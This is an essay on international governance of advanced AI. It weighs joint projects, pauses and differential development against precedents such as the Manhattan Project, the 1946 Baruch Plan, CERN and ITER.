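If leads are only a few months long, a project that wants to pause for a year must first build a longer lead. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's proposal, would do this through the outsized early training runs that the proposal calls for. Governments could help by promising to buy chips years ahead, commissioning power stations and waiving planning rules. It is odd for a safety plan to speed up development, but MacAskill writes in the Forethought note, "I would gladly trade earlier-AGI for the developers having more control." By control he means partly the ability to stop and start.

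The size of the lead this gives the project depends on how fast everyone else is growing. If the largest run outside the project grew fourfold every year, a run three times larger would be nine or ten months ahead in compute, and one ten times larger would be about 20 months ahead. If the project used such a lead to reach AGI ten months early and then paused for ten months, it would deploy on the same date as before, but it would have the extra time between AGI and deployment, when Bostrom thinks it is most valuable. He reaches a similar conclusion from his own model, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When the decision-maker can choose the speed of both stages, the best plan in many scenarios is to hurry before AGI and slow down afterwards.

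The larger runs would speed up development first, with only a promise of caution later. Members who had just paid for the largest training run in history would want a return on it, and some would surely argue that the test results looked good enough. Rivals could also respond with larger runs of their own, which would bring advanced AI sooner without giving anyone a larger lead. If the rivals were hostile and fell far behind, they might gamble on unsafe systems, as happens in some of the race models. A lead in compute would help little if someone stole the weights. MacAskill's plan addresses some of these problems, partly by banning frontier runs elsewhere and requiring very strong security, but without those measures the larger runs would only speed up the race.

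A joint project may also come too late. MacAskill wants the larger runs to start fairly soon, because a project that waits until the end of the decade might need ten trillion dollars for a single run. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If they are right, governments would have little more than a year to negotiate a treaty, raise the money and build the data centres.

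### Slowing some uses and speeding up others

Differential development avoids some of this trade-off by delaying dangerous kinds of AI and speeding up those that are safer or help protect against the dangerous ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* criticises most plans for joint projects, including MacAskill's own, for banning all large training runs outside the project. Such a ban would stop helpful systems along with harmful ones.

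MacAskill worries most about AI that can automate AI research, because it could very quickly turn a manageable system into an unmanageable one. He would therefore give the project a monopoly only on training runs above a compute threshold that aim at automating AI research or chip design, or at technologies such as engineered pathogens. Under one version, trusted companies that accepted oversight could get permission for other large runs. A looser version would require no permission but would make it a crime to build the prohibited kind of system. Few companies can afford such large runs, so the project could audit those companies throughout training or place its own supervisors inside them. MacAskill compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works even though no statute lists every way to commit fraud.

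The project would also pay for what he calls "artificial wisdom", such as AI that forecasts events, analyses policies, helps people think through ethical questions, or finds agreements that leave both sides better off. Governments could fund it through grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy systems that reach a certain standard. People won't think any faster during an intelligence explosion, but these tools might help them keep up for longer. Some would be useful even if a rival had them too, since two countries can more easily agree on a treaty when both can see that they benefit. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could already use most forms of advanced AI.

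Forethought admits that the rules might miss a dangerous capability, or that a third party might train a permitted model a little further into a prohibited one. A bigger difficulty is that current methods favour the wrong abilities: they improve programming, which makes up much of AI research, more than advice about policy or ethics. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models on enormous numbers of problems. Advice about policy or ethics is much harder to check, and models are worse at it. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people.

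A ban on AI that speeds up AI research would also come after such AI is already in use. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. A project could still forbid further improvement, but inspectors would have to decide whether that covers better programming assistants, which are one of the main things AI companies sell. Governments could fund forecasting and negotiation tools without facing this problem, and they could start without a treaty.

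### The cost of waiting for medicine and growth

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the AI kills everyone with probability x, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

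That model allows only a choice between now and never, and Bostrom's answer changes when he adds the option of waiting while safety improves. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work halves it every year, the best wait under his formula is nearly four years, by which time the risk is about 3.4%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. In this second case, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best wait to more than two and a half years, because the distant centuries that make hurrying attractive count for less.

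Even these waits are probably too short for the people Bostrom has in mind. He assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 more years to live on average, so 2.5% of them die in the first year. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. His formula makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is. At the actual rate, a three-month pause would lead to at most about 15 million extra deaths, or about 0.2% of everyone alive, even if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death. By Bostrom's standard, the pause would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.7%.

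His calculation also counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would prevent all later generations from living, while a delay would do them very little harm, so anyone who cares about them should be willing to wait longer. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he left out this perspective and other important factors. Among people alive now, those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, and Bostrom thinks a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favor faster development.

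A pause would also delay economic growth, and Bostrom worries that it could cause a recession and make countries quarrel more over what they have. The size of the loss depends on which kinds of development stop. If governments halted only the largest training runs, companies could keep selling existing models and finding new uses for them, and AI for cancer screening would be unaffected. The loss would be larger if most of the economic value came from models that nobody had yet trained.

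### Unused compute and sudden jumps

If chipmakers and researchers keep working during a pause in training, developers can take a much bigger step when it ends than they could have before it. People in the field call this an overhang. If the supply of chips doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a two-year pause would allow a 36-fold jump in effective compute. Bostrom fears that such a jump would be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have had no practice with the models in between.

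At the same growth rates, a three-month pause would lead to a jump of only about 1.6 times, so this is mainly an argument against long pauses. A joint project could also limit the size of the first training run after a pause and scale up in steps, but only if it controlled all the large data centres. Otherwise, someone else could make the full jump at once. Limiting chip production would reduce the overhang directly, but it would be a much broader intervention and would also delay harmless uses of AI.

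### Losing the lead, and pauses that never end

A pause that binds only careful developers lets less careful ones take the lead. Work could move to less cooperative countries, to secret programmes or, if governments exempted national security, to the military. Bostrom therefore prefers that the front-runner use the time its lead gives it to take precautions. That kind of pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. The competitor might also agree to stop if the evidence of danger is strong enough by then.

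When two countries are level in AI development, neither can slow down alone without falling behind. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could then both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. An exclusive joint project would also let its members slow down together, though it would still have to monitor everyone outside it.

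A pause can start too early or last too long. If governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may conclude that the warnings were false and refuse to pause again when it matters. Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. Each time the launch date arrived, the officials in charge could find a reason to wait a little longer, especially if they were healthy and comfortable themselves. He notes that competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greater with a single dominant developer or an international body that has broad discretion over timing, as many joint projects would. The members of a joint project could agree that any pause ends on a set date unless they vote to renew it, but that would put pressure on them to restart before the testers had finished.

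## What do the atomic bomb project and the 1946 plan for atomic control show?

Between 1941 and 1946 the United States tried both approaches that people now propose for AI. It built the atomic bomb in a secret government project, with Britain and Canada as junior partners, and then offered to hand the technology over to an international authority. The project succeeded, but the offer failed. People who want a national AI project and people who want an international one both cite these years, but they tend to cite different parts.

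### How the bomb project went so fast

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, date the start of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb project, to October 1941. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than four years later. It cost about $2 billion, nearly 1% of a year's American economic output, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The same share of output today would be a little under $300 billion, less than a third of what Forethought expects the largest AI training run to cost by the end of the decade.

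Much of the atomic bomb project's speed came from trying several methods at once. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would work, so at about the same time the army built plants for several methods of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors for making plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran the plants under contract. Rival AI companies already try different methods without being told to, but a merged project would have to do so deliberately, and its management might fund only its favourite.

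The war also removed the usual obstacles. Few members of Congress knew what the money was for, and the project had no customers or shareholders to satisfy.

### Racing a rival that had dropped out

Physicists who had fled Europe pressed for the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission in 1938. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb would probably not be ready in time to affect the war. They kept only a small programme of reactor research, which never produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg captured documents showing how little the Germans had done. For about two years the United States had been racing a rival that had largely given up. It also overestimated its rival in the missile race of the late 1950s.

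The discovery did not slow the project down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining no longer applied. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. In 1985, Rotblat wrote that the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test went ahead ten weeks later.

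The bomb project continued partly because Japan was still fighting and partly out of momentum. Nobody had agreed in advance what to do if the threat of a German bomb turned out to be unfounded, and by the time it did, the project had plants, staff and a nearly finished weapon. A government that starts an AI project because of a foreign rival could decide at the outset what new information about that rival would change its plans.

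### The check on igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could get hot enough to make nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, starting a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this couldn't happen, because the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction released it. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic bomb test. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later recalled that he would have stopped work if the calculated chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. The 1946 report, however, gives safety margins rather than a probability.

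Despite its great hurry, the government's bomb project checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The answer was reassuring, so the episode can't show whether the project would have stopped if the danger had been real. A few physicists also settled the question in secret, although it concerned everyone alive. They had equations that described nuclear reactions well. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether a new model will stay under control, so a similar check on an AI project would probably end in disagreement.

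### What happened to the partners

Britain was the first country to start a concerted bomb programme, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, but it had more pressing uses for its resources and eventually moved its experts into the American programme. In early 1943, American officials restricted what they told the British, and the partnership resumed only after Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement that August. The two countries promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others or share information about it only if both agreed. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian oversaw the arrangement. Canada refined uranium and housed a reactor laboratory.

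The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a formal veto over the use of the atomic bomb, and in July 1945 Britain formally consented to the bombing of Japan. The partnership ended a year later, when the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made it illegal to share most atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress who passed the Act had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, because Roosevelt had kept it secret. Britain started its own bomb programme and tested a weapon in October 1952. The two countries did not resume full cooperation until 1958.

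This should worry any country thinking of joining an American-led AI project. A president's promise did not bind Congress, and Britain had no bomb plants of its own to fall back on. A ratified treaty would be harder to abandon, and a partner with data centres on its own soil, or a copy of the model weights, would still have those if the leading country withdrew. However, the Americans had reasons for caution too. Klaus Fuchs, who came to the project with the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

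### The Acheson–Lilienthal report: own the dangerous part

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out how an international body could control atomic energy. The committee gave the job to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They finished in under eight weeks.

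In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the plan they had started with, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to every atomic plant. Making fuel for a power station is largely the same process as making material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what each plant's owners intended. One uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably of students too, and few talented people would want the job. They would fall behind technically, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

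The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, partly so that it would be the first to know about new dangers. Countries and companies could still do most other research, use radioactive materials in medicine, and run small reactors and some power stations under licence.

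This was an exclusive project, and the ban on work outside it made inspection manageable. Under ordinary inspection, an official who finds a uranium mine must learn where the ore is going. Under the consultants' plan, any mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. The same reasoning applies to AI. If only one project may carry out very large training runs, an inspector who finds such a run elsewhere doesn't need to judge whether its purpose is harmless.

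In case the scheme failed, the consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized those on its territory, others would have time to respond and plants of their own. The United States would have kept its plants during the transition, so it would have been in a strong position if the scheme had collapsed early.

The plan relied partly on the hope that uranium and plutonium could be "denatured", so that they would work in a reactor but not in a bomb without a difficult purification. The consultants wanted to lease this material to countries, though they admitted that new discoveries might weaken this safeguard. Zaidi and Dafoe say the kind of denaturing the plan needed is not possible. Permitted AI models have a similar weakness, because someone could train them further.

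The transition would begin with raw materials, then production plants, and finally weapons. The United States would release information as each stage required it. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Neither the committee nor Barnard and colleagues said when the United States would have to stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues left the timing to negotiators because they thought it could decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked.

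### What Baruch changed

President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch was popular with conservatives in Congress and did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes months of negotiation before he accepted most of the plan.

Baruch mainly added punishment. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the United Nations on 14 June, Baruch (1946) demanded penalties fixed in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running an unlicensed one. He also wanted to suspend the veto that each of the five great powers held in the Security Council, so that none could block its own punishment. He argued that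 a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

Removing the veto would probably have made little difference, though the proposal got a great deal of attention. *Time* reported in *Faces to the Sun* that delegates privately called it "unrealistic", and Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it was irrelevant. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty and started building bombs, the choice would be whether to fight it, and no United Nations voting rule would settle that. But Baruch had told Americans that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

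The order of events mattered more. Baruch proposed that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system of control was working, but he set no date and did not define "adequate". Meanwhile, the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the process while it still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, told Truman much the same in July 1946. He said the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and the United States was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue.

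### The Soviet answer and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed roughly the reverse. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, and its members would destroy their stocks within three months. They would also have six months to pass national laws against violations, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The veto would stay. Because only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have had to disarm before the controls were in place.

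| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous atomic work | The Authority owns and runs all of it, including mines | The Authority owns or manages it, but private companies can mine and refine uranium | Stays with national governments, which promise not to make bombs |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
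| Punishment | Left open | Fixed in the treaty, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, with the veto in place |

Neither side moved much in the next six months. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes one apparent concession, recorded in cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, run from within the Security Council. A few weeks earlier, a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that his country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection. The timing suggests that Stalin was trying to win the argument rather than reach an agreement, though the cables do not prove it.

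The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted on a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable that the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent that evening. Gromyko objected that the control system would lie outside the Security Council, that the treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the United Nations Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The majority was not enough, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The General Assembly endorsed the plan in 1948 by 40 votes to six, but it still could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

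The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why did it fail?

Some authors blame the plan's failure mostly on the American offer. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. There is good evidence that Soviet officials saw it that way. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that any controlling organisation would probably be American, and *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was continuing to negotiate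 mainly for propaganda.

But a fairer offer would probably have failed as well, because Stalin wanted a bomb. He started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to follow its own policies without outside interference or control. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building the bomb. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what Sobolev said at the time and with the Soviet bomb programme then under way.

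Inspection also posed a problem that goodwill might not have solved. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have found the Soviet Union's atomic sites, which the United States could then have bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given one side enough information without seeming like a mortal threat to the other. They think several of the causes of the failure would each have been enough on their own.

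American overconfidence made international control harder to achieve, because politicians who think their lead will last for decades have little reason to give it up. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came four years and one month after the first American one. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and believed that the Soviet Union lacked the skills and high-grade uranium to build a bomb.

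### Could any version have passed?

We can test this by changing the plan one clause at a time. If Baruch had dropped his demand about the veto, he would have removed at most two of Gromyko's three objections, and Gromyko would still have wanted the weapons ban first. If the United States had stopped making bombs at once, it would have met part of that demand, but Franklin Lindsay, the aide who spoke to Sobolev, concluded that this would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have given up what it saw as its main protection against the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Truman's government would not consider that, and Congress would have been unlikely to ratify it.

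Zaidi and Dafoe list a successful preventive strike among the few things that might have led to international control. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, called for an ultimatum under which the United States would use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. It's hard to see how an authority set up by force could have won the trust that the consultants thought it needed.

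In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project and start talking about joint control while the war was still on and nobody had a bomb. Bohr thought he had persuaded Roosevelt, but their meeting mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, and nobody can say whether he would have responded. Still, Bohr's idea was more attractive than later plans because neither country would have had to give up an existing weapon, which was the step that all those plans got stuck on. AI companies and governments are in roughly the same position now, since nobody has built superintelligence yet.

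Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that a bargain might have been possible if the United States and the Soviet Union had been about equal in nuclear and conventional forces. In 1972, after the Soviet Union had built a comparable nuclear arsenal, the two countries did agree to limit some of their weapons. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats those talks as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on a threat to their survival. The talks do suggest that a close race can help with arms control, even though close races are often dangerous in models of AI development. But by 1972 both countries already had thousands of warheads, so the agreement came too late to prevent an arms race.

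All of this comes from a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe had much less evidence about the Soviet side than about the American side, so their account of why Washington hesitated is probably more reliable than their account of what Moscow might have accepted.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Its main proposals were long-term government contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI under the rules that let the Pentagon get supplies ahead of other buyers. These measures would involve less government control than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests.

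President Trump's executive order of November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission, also invoked the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy, whose laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, to combine supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. Unlike the commission's plan, the mission is not really about winning a race. AGI is not its stated goal, and private companies continue to develop the most capable systems.

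The history supports part of the commission's case, since a government can fit a great deal of engineering into a few years if it gives a project enough money and top priority. It is more doubtful that such a project would keep the United States ahead. The Manhattan Project's lead lasted four years, despite strict secrecy. Fuchs's spying was one reason it didn't last longer. Another was the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb worked, which the government published six days after Hiroshima. Groves allowed this because he wanted to justify the expense and set limits on what people could discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. When he cut a sentence about an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors from the second edition, Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

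Leading AI developers are months rather than years ahead of their rivals, and much of the knowledge is already public or held by people who change jobs. A national project might guard its model weights better than companies do, but every rival would also learn from it how important the American government thought advanced AI was. The use of the atomic bomb sped up the Soviet programme and restarted Britain's.

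Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) objects instead that AGI would have uses throughout the economy, most of them probably commercial, whereas the Manhattan Project made a weapon for one customer. A government could lock the bomb away between wars, but it could hardly lock away AGI, which would be the most useful product in the economy.

### An international authority for AI

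Advocates of international control mostly cite the 1946 plan as a warning. ControlAI concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, so an AI agreement should make giving it up politically easier. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions a 2024 proposal by Emery-Xu and others that explicitly revives the original Acheson–Lilienthal concept.

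Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the more modest lesson that a single powerful monopoly on superintelligence may be far less feasible than targeted enforcement. The history of nuclear weapons supports this, since targeted enforcement is roughly what followed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nationally owned atomic plants, which is close to the system the consultants had rejected. They thought the chances of safety under national ownership were "hopeless", yet 80 years later only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Some countries even enrich uranium together, as Britain, Germany and the Netherlands do through their company Urenco.

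So the consultants were probably too pessimistic about inspection, but it has been used for an easier task than the one they had in mind. It has helped to stop most countries from getting the bomb, while the countries that already had it kept it and built many more. A similar system might be good enough for AI if a country can safely live beside a rival that has superintelligence. But if even one uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe, a system that leaves the leading countries free to build it would fail at its main task, and the consultants' argument for a monopoly would be much stronger.

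### Where AI differs from the bomb

The 1946 plan depended on uranium, the only natural material that could start a chain reaction. Rich deposits existed in only a few places, so an authority that controlled uranium would control every later step. Barnard and colleagues wrote that their problem would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy came from clay, iron or another common material. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) contrasts this with AI, which doesn't depend on specific materials in the same way.

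The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, which few factories can make and an AI authority could count. But the comparison weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips, whereas no discovery since 1946 has made it possible to build a bomb from a tiny amount of uranium. The consultants expected their line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to redraw it as the science changed. An AI authority would have to redraw its line much more often, mostly to ban smaller projects.

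Governments also owned nearly everything that mattered to atomic energy in 1946. The American government had the bombs, the plants and most of the secrets, so Truman could offer to hand them over without buying out any shareholders. A president who made the same offer for AI today would be offering the property of private companies, some of which earn billions of dollars from it every month. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep advancing AI whatever governments do. That may be too strong, since governments can ban AI development, but they would have to fight a large industry to do it.

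In 1946 there was no nuclear power industry. The consultants thought the first useful power reactors were still some years away, and the only product ready for use was a weapon. A country that joined the Authority would have given up hopes of cheap electricity, though it could still have got some of that electricity. By contrast, countries that halted frontier AI would lose some growth and medical progress.

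The bomb project also had a clear finish, because everyone at the test could see whether the device exploded. AI has no equivalent moment, which is why Forethought's draft treaty includes an expert committee. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, extra warheads add little, and this eventually made it easier to agree on limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which more AI stops helping.

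Diplomats in 1946 had also just seen what the weapon did to two cities, at the end of a war that had made ordinary politics look like a failure. Because of that shock, a proposal as radical as Baruch's got through the State Department in a few months. AI has not yet caused a comparable shock, and many of the worst accidents people fear still sound like science fiction to most politicians. But the Soviet Union of 1946 was closed to foreigners and had almost no economic ties to the United States, whereas American and Chinese AI researchers read each other's papers and the two countries' economies depend on each other. Each government therefore knows far more about the other's AI industry than Truman knew about Stalin's bomb project.

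## How have later shared projects fared on speed, cost and secrecy?

The authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed never existed, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. People who want a shared AI project usually point to others that governments have set up since. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites CERN, the ITER fusion reactor, the Human Genome Project, the aircraft maker Airbus and the satellite consortium Intelsat, but acknowledges in a note that these models would need significant changes to move fast enough for AI. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, while ITER is running 18 years behind its first schedule.

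### CERN: equal votes and nothing to hide

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists had emigrated, and those who remained had no accelerators comparable to the ones American physicists were getting. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces the main documents that led to a joint laboratory. They begin with a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949, followed by a UNESCO resolution in 1950, a provisional agreement in February 1952 and a convention in July 1953. The convention came into force in September 1954, almost five years after de Broglie's message. That is a respectable pace for a new treaty organisation, but AI companies would release many generations of models in the same time.

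CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, gives each member state one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget, a large new accelerator and the choice of a director-general each need two thirds. Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. In the first years Britain and France each paid just under 24% of the bill, while Greece, with an equal vote, paid about 1%. A government that falls about two years behind on its payments loses its vote.

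Members also choose which of CERN's programmes to join. They pay only for those and generally vote only on those, so the laboratory can start building a new machine without persuading every member to fund it. Contributions go into a common budget, and the director-general runs the laboratory with staff who may not take instructions from any government. When a supplier is late, CERN can put pressure on it directly, as any customer could.

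CERN has mostly delivered what it promised, though not always on time. Its convention called for a proton accelerator of more than 10 billion electronvolts, and in November 1959 the machine reached 24 billion, which briefly made it the most powerful in the world. In the mid-1990s CERN planned to start the Large Hadron Collider in 2005 and budgeted about 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator. A review in 2001 found that it would cost about 480 million more, an overrun of about 18%. The first beam went round in September 2008, but an electrical fault wrecked part of the machine nine days later, and the first collisions came in November 2009, more than four years late. Experiments at the collider discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

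Governments could agree on CERN more easily because they had so little to lose. Nobody expected to make money or weapons from high-energy particles, so a country that joined gave up neither secrets nor a future industry. The planners had also considered a shared nuclear reactor, but dropped it because reactors had military and commercial uses. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, though any member may withhold information that it considers important to its own security.

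In 1957 six European countries, most of them CERN members, founded Euratom, which was supposed to develop nuclear reactors jointly, work that CERN had left out. Its research programme had stalled by the late 1960s, largely because France and other members preferred to back their own designs and manufacturers. Advanced AI has much more in common with reactors than with particle physics, and a duty to publish everything, like CERN's, would make the most dangerous results available to everyone.

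### ITER: seven members and no single budget

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Powerful magnets will hold a very hot gas inside a doughnut-shaped chamber, and the reactor is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating puts in. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed international work on fusion at their first summit in 1985. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the United States left in 1998 because of the cost and came back in 2003, and the partners then spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build it. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the treaty in November 2006.

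ITER's members mostly contribute parts rather than money. The European Union owes about 45% of the construction and the other six members owe about 9% each. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), each member normally contributes through its own domestic agency, which hires manufacturers. According to *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) from Fusion for Energy, the European agency, each package of work has a fixed value in credits, which a member earns as ITER accepts the work, whatever it cost. If two members each owe a part worth 100 credits, and one spends the equivalent of 80 credits and the other 180, both earn 100.

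This protects each member from the others' overspending, but it also means that nobody controls or even knows the total cost. When ITER announced its latest delay in 2024, its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, would not give reporters a total cost for the project, because contributions in kind made the question too complex.

Governments accepted the arrangement because they wanted their own industries to learn how to build a reactor, so they divided even single components between countries. European and South Korean factories make the nine sectors of the reactor chamber, and European and Japanese factories shared the 19 giant magnet coils, each 17 metres tall. Parts from different continents have to fit together almost perfectly, but engineers found sectors with misshapen edges, as well as cracks in pipes that cool the thermal shields. In 2023 they had to lift out a 1,000-tonne module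 that they had installed the year before.

ITER's director-general is responsible for the schedule but has limited power over the people who determine it. A manufacturer that falls behind usually has its contract with a member's domestic agency rather than with ITER. The governing council can move work from one member to another only if the members concerned consent. It also needs unanimity to appoint a director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or alter the main management structure. On most other matters it seeks consensus and, if that fails, takes a vote weighted by contributions. In 2014 an independent report found the project in "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul. Since 2015 a central reserve fund has paid for design changes that ITER asks suppliers to make, so these changes no longer have to begin with an argument over whose budget will cover them.

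When the members signed the treaty, CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reported that ITER would start up in 2016 and cost about €5 billion to build. By 2010 the estimate was around €15 billion. The planned start slipped to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. In 2024 it slipped again, to 2034. The European Court of Auditors puts Europe's share of the cost at €25.8 billion in 2024 prices, including about €4.2 billion due to the latest schedule. That share is about five times the original estimate for the whole reactor, although nearly two decades of inflation account for some of the difference.

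ITER's latest delay is less serious than the move from 2025 to 2034 suggests. The 2025 start would have been only a brief test of an incomplete machine, which Barabaschi called "rather symbolic", whereas the reactor that starts in 2034 should have many more of its systems in place. The date for using deuterium-tritium fuel, which the reactor is designed to run on, slipped by four years, from 2035 to 2039.

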